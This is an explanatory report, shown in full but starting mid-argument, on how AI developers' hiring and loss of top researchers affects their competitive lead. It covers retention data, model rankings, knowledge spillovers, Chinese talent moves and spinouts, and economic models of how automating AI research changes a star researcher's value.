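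The best-paid quarter of employees is the most relevant group for AI. High earners normally leave less often than their colleagues, but Kim found that among acquired staff they left more often. The difference appeared only in the second year, and he suggests they were waiting for their first shares to vest. A buyer that checks retention after twelve months may therefore miss the departure of its most valuable recruits.

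Buyers can apparently learn from experience. Among companies that bought several startups, the departure rate averaged about 60% and was 0.9 percentage points lower for each earlier purchase. Experienced buyers seem to have become better at keeping people who did not fit in easily. Kim found no sign that they had also become better at choosing startups that suited them.

The records don't show whether a worker resigned or was dismissed, so part of the gap could come from buyers cutting jobs they didn't need. Kim reduced this problem by leaving out anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters. He also found that acquired workers who left were not noticeably more likely to become unemployed than other workers who left. Departure rates were much the same at startups with and without patents. They should have been higher at startups with patents if buyers mainly wanted the technology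 and then dismissed the staff.

The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found that the gap between acquired employees and ordinary hires was smaller if the acquired employees had worked at the startup for a long time, if the founders stayed, or if the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit.

These results apply only partly to license-and-hire deals. Inflection's staff could refuse their individual offers, so under Kim's explanation they should leave less often than people whose company was sold without their knowledge. But their choice was limited, because refusing meant staying at a startup that was losing almost all its other employees. The deals usually bring the founders along, which should help retention at first. If a founder later leaves, that could unsettle the rest of the team, though Kim's data end years before any of these deals and his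 main results exclude founders.

### Which AI developers keep their staff?

The most widely quoted retention figures for AI companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. They show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Newer figures from the data company Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), compare how many researchers and advanced engineers joined each company with how many left.

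| Developer | Still there after two years | Average yearly loss this implies | People joining for each who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire's figures predate Meta's hiring spree, so they do not show whether the people who accepted its offers stayed. They also cover whole workforces rather than top researchers. Meta carried out two rounds of mass layoffs in 2022 and 2023, which would lower its figure even if nobody had wanted to leave.

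Zeki's ratio is newer, but it is not a retention rate. The ratio of people joining to people leaving is

1 + growth ÷ departures,

with both measured over the same period. Suppose three companies each lose 5% of their researchers in a year. If the first grows by 5%, it has two people joining for every one who leaves. A company growing by 55% has 12, and one growing by 105% has 22. All three are equally good at keeping staff, but a reader could easily take the last for a far better employer.

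DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. More departures or slower growth could explain the fall. Zeki's figures on where people went are more worrying for Google, because 60% of those who left DeepMind in the preceding 12 months joined three direct competitors (25% Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI).

Meta's reputation also depends on the measure. SignalFire's spring 2025 report ranked it last of the four for retention. A few months later, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) called it "Best in Show" among large technology companies because, by SignalFire's count, two engineers joined for every one who left. Meta could lose a fifth of a group of recruits each year and still do well on the second measure by hiring quickly.

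Anthropic does well on every count. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one (Fortune, 2025). Some of this may reflect the companies' sizes. If a company with 5,000 engineers and one with 500 each lose 1% of them to the other, the smaller company gains 50 and loses five, a ratio of ten to one, even though engineers at both are equally willing to move. SignalFire acknowledged that some imbalance was likely because DeepMind's staff was larger and had been there longer, but still found the scale striking.

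### Did the buyers' models improve?

Google's position improved while Shazeer was there, then slipped before he left. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the lead on the Intelligence Index, a combination of ten benchmarks from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored 57, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 53 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 51, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By June, Kahn found that Google's best models were often outside the top five on various rankings, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI and some Chinese models.

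Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell more than 5% on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures. Kahn attributes the fall to the departures, but Fortune also reported at about that time that markets were tumbling worldwide. Even if the departures caused the fall, it would be a poor measure of the two men's value. Alphabet was worth trillions of dollars, so 5% was at least $100 billion, far more than anyone has offered for a researcher. Investors who sold because of the news were probably judging Google as a whole, perhaps concluding that its own staff no longer expected it to win.

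That pessimism looked premature by the autumn, when Google was plainly still competing at the frontier. Artificial Analysis headlined an October report "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1". The headline alone does not establish that Google had the best model overall, and in mid-November Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon had slightly improved on Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

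Meta started from a much weaker position. Its new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. The model reached the top five in Artificial Analysis's tests, a large improvement on the disappointing Llama 4. Meta's spending had coincided with a recovery, but in December 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

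Microsoft and Amazon, which made the earliest deals, have gained less ground with frontier models. In August 2025, 17 months after hiring Inflection's team, Microsoft released a preview of MAI-1, the first large model its AI division had trained entirely on its own. The model entered LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, in 13th place for text. In June 2026, Kahn reported that Microsoft was worried about Anthropic's and OpenAI's power over prices and was considering offering DeepSeek's models to its customers. Microsoft would have had less reason to worry if it had a leading model of its own. Adept's former staff helped Amazon build Nova Act, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, but Amazon's models have not led the field either.

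A deal may be profitable even if the buyer doesn't have the best model. Microsoft might save a lot of money by running a cheaper model of its own for routine requests. Google had a coding product within four months of hiring Windsurf's leaders, and that product could be worth the price of the deal if enough programmers use it. But a company can make commercial gains like these without narrowing a rival's lead.

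### Why the sequence of events proves little

The order of events alone doesn't show that Shazeer's return to Google in 2024 caused the success that followed. Google's models later lost ground while he was co-leading them and recovered after he left, so the same reasoning would suggest that he was holding Google back, which hardly anyone would accept.

The delay between a researcher's work and a model's release is one reason for caution. A new recruit has to learn the company's systems, run experiments, persuade colleagues to adopt the results and wait for the next big training run, which is followed by further training and testing. If this takes nine months, a model released three months after a researcher changes companies may contain their last six months of work if it comes from the old employer, but almost none of their work if it comes from the new one. Shazeer may therefore have contributed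 to Google's autumn models but very little to OpenAI's.

While Meta's recruits were building Muse Spark, the company was also expanding its data centres. In August 2025 it divided the new lab into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there. Yann LeCun, the founder of Meta's research laboratory, left in November to start his own company. Any of these changes could have helped or hurt Muse Spark. A model's rank also depends on when competitors release theirs, so Google could fall from first to sixth in four months without its model getting worse.

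The effect of a hiring spree is also hard to judge because companies spend most on recruitment when they have just done badly, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one. Suppose a developer's rank varies randomly between first and ninth, with an average of fifth, and it goes on a hiring spree whenever it comes eighth or ninth. Its next model will come fifth on average, an improvement of three and a half places, even if the recruits contribute nothing. Meta hired after Llama 4, so some recovery was likely anyway. Muse Spark's jump was probably too large to be luck alone, but the recruits can't be credited with all of it.

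Even a perfect correlation between retention and model rank would not show which one caused the other. Anthropic had the highest retention in SignalFire's figures and the highest-ranked model in November 2026. Keeping its researchers may have helped it build good models. But researchers also like to work where the models are good, and Anthropic's rising value made their shares expensive to give up.

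Research on another profession gives a better idea of how well star performers do after changing employers. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied leading Wall Street stock analysts, whom investors rank every year. Those who changed employers performed worse on average for at least five years. The decline was greatest among analysts who moved alone or joined a weaker firm. Those who brought colleagues with them, or moved to a stronger firm, showed no significant decline.

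AI researchers work more collectively than analysts, so they may depend even more on familiar colleagues and tools. If so, hiring a working team, as Microsoft did from Inflection, should preserve more of the researchers' skill than assembling stars from five companies, as Meta did. The results so far don't support this, since Meta's model ranked higher than Microsoft's. But Meta also hired people who had recently built frontier models and gave them far more compute than Inflection's team had ever had.

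Thinking Machines offers some evidence about companies that lost researchers. In July 2026, after Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had left, it released its first large model, Inkling, which anyone could download. Press reports called it the strongest such model from outside China. The company had about 100 employees and had lost several of its founders, but it still produced a respectable model, partly by borrowing from two Chinese developers. It drew on the published design of DeepSeek-V3 and trained Inkling on text generated by one of Moonshot's models. The founders who left might have taken Inkling further, but much of what the company needed was available without hiring anyone.

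## Does hiring away researchers lengthen a lead or spread knowledge to rivals?

A researcher who changes employers takes along some of the old company's know-how, an effect economists call a knowledge spillover. Whether a move lengthens or shortens a lead depends mostly on who hires from whom. A follower that hires from the leader gains know-how it lacked, while a leader that hires from a follower mostly gains labour.

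### What a researcher can carry

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, warning about spies, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." An employee could remember such a secret, along with a data mixture or the settings that keep a very large training run stable.

Her knowledge of what failed may be worth even more. If she has watched ten promising ideas fail, and each would cost $5 million to test, she can save her new employer $50 million and several months.

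Some knowledge spreads without anyone changing jobs. Wallstreetcn reports that some Chinese researchers describe their team's methods in job interviews, and that technical details leak most often this way.

A researcher who moves to a rival leaves behind the old lab's chips, code, cleaned data and colleagues. Training settings that work on 100,000 chips may be of little use to a lab with 1,000. Amodei argued that however cheap good methods become, a developer with more chips can still use those methods to train a better model.

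According to the research organisation RAND, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a recruit whose knowledge doubled what a company got from its compute would bring it about eight months of progress. A 1% improvement would bring only three or four days and barely change the lead, but it could still justify an enormous salary, because it could save a company with a $10 billion research budget $100 million a year.

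RAND thinks that leaked methods could save a rival years, but Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* (2026) argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce". It points out that models anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If that is right, a follower gains less from any one recruit than you would expect from the pay war.

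### Who gains more from a move?

Suppose there are 100 useful tricks for training models, and the leader knows a random 80 of them while the follower knows a random 50. About 40 of the leader's tricks will be new to the follower, but only about 10 of the follower's will be new to the leader. The follower can therefore learn about four times as much by hiring the leader's staff as the leader can by hiring the follower's.

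Evidence from manufacturing shows a similar difference. Because successful firms may simply attract better recruits, Akerman and Holzheu (2025), in *The Role of Workers in Knowledge Diffusion Across Firms*, looked at Swedish firms whose neighbours in the same industry had suddenly lost foreign customers and shed workers. Local firms' productivity rose if those neighbours had been more productive than the median firm, but not if they had been less productive.

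Akerman and Holzheu estimate that hiring from a more productive firm closed between 13% and 21% of the productivity gap. At that rate, a six-month lead in AI would shrink by about a month, though nobody has shown that the estimate applies to AI. When the hiring firm was already ahead, the size of the gap made no visible difference.

Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, also found that Danish manufacturers gained productivity by hiring workers from more productive firms. The gain was equivalent to 0.35% a year for an average firm, and it was larger when the recruits were more educated, more skilled or had spent longer at their old employer.

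*The productivity effects of worker mobility between heterogeneous firms* uses German data to rank workplaces by their median wage and finds that productivity seemed to rise when they hired from lower-paying ones. This is probably because the recruits were among the best people at their old workplaces and had to leave to advance. A leader that hires from a follower can select in the same way, so its recruits may be unusually good.

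*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) covers 3,502 listed US companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies that hired AI workers from AI-intensive employers sold more for the same inputs. The effect was small, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. Relative to their numbers, the effect was two to three times as large as earlier studies had found for ordinary IT staff.

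Most of the benefit came from hiring out of companies with flat hierarchies. However, Wang and colleagues measure flatness by dividing a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, and they allow at most 12 levels. Very large companies therefore count as flat almost automatically, so the result may partly reflect a benefit of hiring from large companies.

### A lead that leaks

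A simple model shows how hiring and departures affect a lead. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a leader's own work adds *a* months to its lead each year, while rivals learn enough to remove a fraction *k* of whatever the lead is. The lead, *L*, then changes each year by

*a* − *k* × *L*,

and it stops changing when it reaches *a*/*k*.

With *a* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, the lead settles at four months, where the leader gains two months a year and loses two. A longer lead would shrink because rivals would have more to copy. If departures double *k* to 1, the lead settles at two months. Most of this drop comes in the first year, when the lead falls from four months to about 2.7.

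The table shows how much faster the leader would have to progress to make up for a faster leak.

| Leak rate (*k*) | Lead if growth stays at 2 months a year | Growth needed to keep a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 months | 1 month a year |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 2 months a year |
| 0.625 | 3.2 months | 2.5 months a year |
| 0.75 | 2.7 months | 3 months a year |
| 1 | 2 months | 4 months a year |

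Hiring lengthens the lead only if it raises growth by a larger percentage than it raises the leak. Suppose a leader recruits stars who speed up its work by 25%, but their pay annoys existing staff, and enough of them leave to increase the leak by 50%. The lead falls from 4 months to 3.3, even though the leader's work is faster. Keeping people can be the better investment. If the leader instead reduces the original leak by a quarter, its lead grows to 5.3 months. Reaching 5.3 months through faster work alone would require a third more growth.

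Rivals also learn without hiring. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs put much more effort into an idea once one lab has shown it works. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasons.

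Suppose people changing jobs account for only 0.2 of the original leak of 0.5. Doubling departures would then raise the total to 0.7 and reduce the lead to 2.9 months, a smaller loss than before. Preventing every departure would extend the lead to 6.7 months but not make it permanent.

### What happens to the people left behind?

Losing a researcher can also slow the old employer's work. The best evidence comes from deaths, because a scientist who resigns may be leaving a team already in decline. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, and compared their coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who had not died.

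The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so together they lost roughly the full output of two to four coauthors, in addition to the star's own work. Coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost the most. Coauthors of stars who were well connected to funders did not lose more than the others, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing the star's influence.

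The effect could be larger in AI because a pretraining team works together every day, while the coauthors were professors who typically ran their own laboratories. It could also be smaller, because an AI company keeps the departing researcher's code and can hire a replacement with similar experience. The loss of a star can also make room for new ideas. After an eminent scientist dies, researchers who had never worked with them start to publish more in the field.

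This gives a leader another possible reason to hire from a follower, since the follower's remaining researchers may get less done even if the recruit teaches the leader nothing. But unlike a death, which harms one team without helping another, a researcher's move from the leader to a rival slows the leader and speeds up the rival.

### China's moving recipes

The clearest recent accounts of know-how moving with people come from Chinese developers. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) summarises the news outlet Tech Planet's count of more than 100 senior departures in a year. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the ByteDance team that builds its main AI models. About 30 of them reportedly joined Tencent, where they worked on computing infrastructure, data and image models. Fewer went to Alibaba.

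Wallstreetcn gives two examples of researchers taking know-how to a rival. Zhou Chang, who had led the pretraining of Alibaba's models for images and text, joined ByteDance in late 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. The article credits him with a rapid improvement that laid the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's popular video generator. Cheng Ye'an, a main contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and helped train its Kimi K3 model to write software, one of Zhipu's strengths.

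The article compares a researcher who changes employers to a chef who takes a recipe to another restaurant: no restaurant stays ahead for long, but more of them serve good food. The examples fit that description, but journalists chose them because the new employers succeeded, and Zhou's contribution to Seedance is hard to separate from that of ByteDance's other researchers.

A company can also recruit systematically across a rival's team instead of hiring only its stars. An employee of one large developer told 36Kr that the company was copying ByteDance's data operation by recruiting someone from each job in it and doubling their pay. Hiring this way could reproduce much of the know-how that is spread across a team.

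Where people go matters as much as how many leave. The 30 who joined Tencent took what they knew to a direct competitor. Many other former ByteDance staff founded companies that make AI agents or creative tools, and ChinaTechNews reports that they largely avoided competing in general-purpose models. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining. When a researcher leaves ByteDance for a carmaker, ByteDance loses her labour, but her move doesn't help any of those rivals catch up.

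The competition has raised pay at every level. The table gives Wallstreetcn's figures, converted at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A few leaders of each company's model team | Up to 100 million or more a year | $14 million or more |
| The 10 to 20 best-known researchers at each large company | Over 10 million a year | Over $1.4 million |
| Dozens of top new graduates at each company | 5 million or more a year | $700,000 or more |
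| Ordinary model researchers | 2–3 million a year | $280,000–$420,000 |
| Doctoral interns in core research areas | 5,000–6,000 a day | $700–$830 |

A researcher at a large company said that ordinary colleagues now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, twice as much as in 2025. At the end of 2025, one large company offered triple pay to people at leading startups. According to ChinaTechNews, recruiters now think it takes at least 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) to attract a senior researcher from DeepSeek.

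ByteDance responded to staff departures by spending 35% more on bonuses and raising the maximum salary at every level. It also gives AI staff "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot, with a set price and opportunities to sell them back. An investor told 36Kr that such awards can keep people whom a competitor might hire, but not those who really want to start a company.

A recruiter told Tech Planet that DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their staff much better than the large companies, and that only one person had recently left DeepSeek's core team, to found a startup. The recruiter also thought that ByteDance's losses looked dramatic partly because it employed so many AI researchers. Calculating a departure rate from the 70 departures would require knowing how many people worked at Seed.

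### Spinouts

A spinout is a company founded by people who leave an established one, and Anthropic is the most important example in AI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic together. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that they had not felt OpenAI's leaders were taking the technology's risks seriously enough.

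The group had measured how models improve with more compute and data when training one cost as little as $1,000, and predicted that the improvement would continue when training cost billions. This idea is easy to state, but few people believed it at the time. The founders had also trained the largest language models then in existence, but they still needed investors to pay for chips.

Anthropic had no revenue in 2021. Big Technology reports that its annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July, and by November 2026 its best model ranked above OpenAI's. OpenAI had trained some of the people who overtook it, and it couldn't use noncompetes to delay them because California bans them.

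Few spinouts are likely to do as well. Aesop Academy (2026), summarising a CNBC report, lists the funding raised by recent startups whose founders came from the leading developers. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1 billion after he left Meta. Humans&, with founders from Anthropic and xAI, raised $480 million. Ricursive Intelligence raised $335 million and Periodic Labs raised $300 million.

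Together, the five raised about $3.2 billion. Inflection alone had raised $1.5 billion and still could not keep up with the frontier, so most of the new companies will probably have to do something other than build bigger versions of the same models. Many of their founders want to do something different. They told CNBC that large developers leave less time for exploratory research as they compete to release products. These startups take people from the leader but may not help a direct rival for years.

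That can change if the startup fails or its founders lose patience. Several researchers left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, and some of them later went to Meta, so a startup can be a stop on the way from one large developer to another. In the wider economy, the rate at which inventors start companies fell by 44% in 15 years, according to slides by the economist Ufuk Akcigit published by the Kansas City Fed.

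### Do large companies waste the people they hire?

Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, linked the job histories of more than 760,000 US inventors to their patents. They compared inventors who joined large incumbents (over 20 years old, with more than 1,000 employees) with inventors who joined companies no more than five years old. The inventors who joined incumbents earned 12.6% more, but their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. Neither age nor promotion into management explained the difference.

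Akcigit and Goldschlag suggest that an incumbent may pay an inventor to keep an idea out of use. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 from an existing product, and the inventor's idea would raise that to 12 but cost 5 to develop. The incumbent would spend 5 to gain only 2, so it would not develop the idea. But a newcomer would spend 5 to earn 12, and the incumbent would lose its 10. The incumbent can therefore afford to pay the inventor well not to develop the idea.

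A frontier developer is unlikely to ignore a method that improves its next model, since rivals would soon find it too. It has more reason to neglect research that could make its present approach obsolete, which may be partly why exploratory researchers leave. Google and Meta are old and large enough to count as incumbents in this study, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

Hiring can protect an incumbent even if it wastes talent. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) describes an incumbent that hires to raise the wage every newcomer has to pay, rather than to keep a particular person from a rival. A company with 100 researchers might raise pay by $1 million each, which would cost it $100 million. A startup that needs 20 similar researchers would then have to find another $20 million, which could be more than it has.

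Hiring away researchers can lengthen a lead only if higher pay attracts few new ones. Using patent data from 1970 to 2019, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in the value of patents in a field attracted 0.14% more inventors. At that rate, doubling the reward would attract about 10% more inventors. Industries where incumbents spent more on research also had fewer new companies, particularly where researchers were scarce. But high pay has not stopped well-known AI researchers from raising hundreds of millions of dollars for startups, so it is probably a bigger obstacle for founders investors don't know.

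### When talent attracts talent

The strongest case for capturing researchers is that a lead can help a company hire more of them. A good model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and researchers want to work where there are chips and strong colleagues. Access to unreleased models may be another reason to stay. Wallstreetcn found that many young Chinese researchers cared less about immediate cash than about helping to train a leading model, because that would improve their later prospects.

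This changes the earlier model. Suppose each month of lead attracts enough people and compute to add *b* months to the lead each year. The lead then settles at

*a*/(*k* − *b*).

With *a* = 2, *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, the lead settles at eight months instead of four. If *b* reaches 0.5, the lead never stops growing. It might then make sense for a company to pay more for a star than the star's own work is worth, because other researchers would follow.

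The best data on whether hiring works this way come from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top 10% of companies by AI hiring made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. The equivalent share for other jobs stayed at around 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less concentrated than other hiring.

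Li and colleagues' estimate for the US implies that a company with twice as many past AI hires as another attracted about 2.06 times as many new ones, slightly more than in proportion. For other jobs, the figure was about 1.95. Companies that moved sharply towards the centre of the network were later worth about 10% more than similar companies. Their profits did not clearly rise, and Li and colleagues accept that good prospects may have attracted both workers and investors.

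The companies at the centre of AI hiring also changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how many AI workers they attracted, giving more weight to hires from other central companies. On average, 27% of the US companies in the top tenth dropped out of it the next year, compared with under 10% for other jobs. But the top tenth contained more than 200 companies in 2022, so a newcomer could enter it without threatening Google or Amazon. AI workers also made fewer moves than other workers, which would by itself make their ranking less stable. The study doesn't cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies, so it leaves out the spinout that did most to change which companies lead.

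## In theory, does automating AI research make top researchers more or less valuable?

Suppose AI does 90% of a company's research work 100 times faster than people did, while people still do the other 10% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 10.9, making research about 9.2 times faster overall. The human work would take up 10 of those 10.9 days.

Now suppose a better researcher does the human part 10% faster. It takes 9.1 days instead of 10, and the company gets about 9% more research done. Before automation, she would have saved the same 0.9 days out of 100, a gain of only 0.9%. Automation has made the same skill about ten times as valuable in percentage terms.

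| Speed of the automated 90% | Speed of research overall | Gain from doing the human 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.7% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 5.0% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 10% |

Her advantage disappears when AI can also do the last tenth. If AI does that part 100 times faster too, the whole project takes one day, and a researcher who is 10% faster than her colleagues is far too slow to help.

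*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Research is twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, ten times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. In the median forecast, AI passes 99% in late 2032. The model is built so that AI never reaches 100%, which means people remain the bottleneck however small their share of the work becomes.

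### Does more valuable work mean higher pay?

In the theoretical model of a whole economy in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation pushes wages up by making people more productive, since machines do everything around them, but pushes wages down by crowding people into the few tasks that are left. If the tasks can't easily replace one another, the two effects eventually cancel out and wages stop growing. At an AI developer, the crowding would probably hurt ordinary staff more than top researchers, because an engineer whose coding has been automated can't necessarily choose good experiments.

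Even if the best researchers remain highly paid, companies may employ far fewer of them. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the number of human jobs and the total pay for them shrink at the same rate near full automation, so pay per remaining job can stay high. If a company with 1,000 researchers on $2 million each kept only 50 at the same pay, its wage bill would fall from $2 billion to $100 million.

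It is unclear how long AI research would still need humans for part of the work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that partial automation is the cheapest choice for many tasks, because the last step to full automation costs disproportionately more. But that analysis covers ordinary occupations, and a frontier AI developer would have an unusually strong reason to pay for the last step, since the remaining human work would be delaying all the rest.

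Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes a much faster decline. At his central estimate, each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. Two doublings would cut a human share of 10% to 1.6%, which would take less than nine months at the recent doubling time he uses, 131 days. The calculation uses task length as the measure of difficulty, but deciding whether to stop a training run might take a person ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a month of coding.

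Tadepalli's model divides research into separate tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all. He does this because simpler models add up everyone's work, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, even unlimited AI labour can speed up research only so far. If AI does 90% of the tasks and no task can make up for another, his formula gives a maximum of ten times the original speed, as in the table above. If the tasks can partly make up for one another, as he assumes in his main estimate, the maximum is about 370 times.

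### What if experiments are the bottleneck?

Research also needs compute for experiments, and how much a star is worth depends on whether labour can replace it. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

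*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

Here *F* is the effective amount of research, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour by people or AI systems. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about *σ*% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the company can do with the other. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>*γ*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>.

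The table sets *γ* at 0.5 and shows what happens when AI adds labour but the company gets no more compute. Like *TasteVal*, it treats research taste as a multiplier on compute, so 10% better taste has the same effect as 10% more compute.

| Research labour | Research if *σ* = 2 | Gain from 10% better taste | Research if *σ* = 0.5 | Gain from 10% better taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9% | 1 | 4.8% |
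| 10 | 4.3 | 2.4% | 1.8 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.9% | 2.0 | 9.9% |

At first, better research taste is worth about the same whether or not labour can easily replace compute. If it can, a hundredfold increase in labour makes taste much less important, because the company can make up for a shortage of experiments with more thinking. AI labour also shrinks the relative contribution of people who are simply very productive. A star who does the work of ten people adds 1% to a staff of 1,000, but only 0.001% once AI systems are doing the work of another million.

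If labour and compute are complements, the pace of research in this example can at most double, however many AI workers the company adds. Beyond that, the company can only speed up research by getting more compute or using it better, so good research taste becomes twice as valuable.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a lab that has room for ten large experiments. A star learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two, so the star gets 50% more insights from the same chips. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two insights. Epoch AI expects the pay premium for stars to grow as researchers direct more AI systems.

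That prediction depends on people keeping better research taste than AI, because scarce compute makes good taste valuable whether it comes from a person or an AI.

### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* using data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They compared the ratio of compute to staff with the relative prices of the two. Their two estimates support opposite conclusions.

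- When they measured compute directly, they got 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily.
- When they measured experiments close in size to the company's largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the period, staff took a shrinking share of the companies' research spending. Judging by the price of compute, the companies apparently switched to it because it was getting cheaper. But their models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. By that measure, the companies spent more on experiments because they couldn't do without them.

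The data can't settle which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but holding it fixed assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

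Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, then measure how much each achieves. This would be expensive, but AI workers could stand in for some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Taste in models of an intelligence explosion

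The substitution question matters most to people who study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster without new chips. The research organisation Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast AI software could improve with unlimited AI labour but fixed compute. The answer depends heavily on *σ*. With *γ* at 0.5, progress could be at most twice as fast as today if *σ* is 0.5, 32 times as fast if it is 0.83, and about 1,000 times as fast if it is 0.91. If *σ* is 1, there is no limit. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89 is below 1, but the same formula would still allow a speed-up of roughly 300 times.

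Forethought thinks *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from the rest of the economy. Those estimates come from cases such as factories hiring more workers, so they are weak evidence about workers who become smarter or think faster. More efficient AI software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

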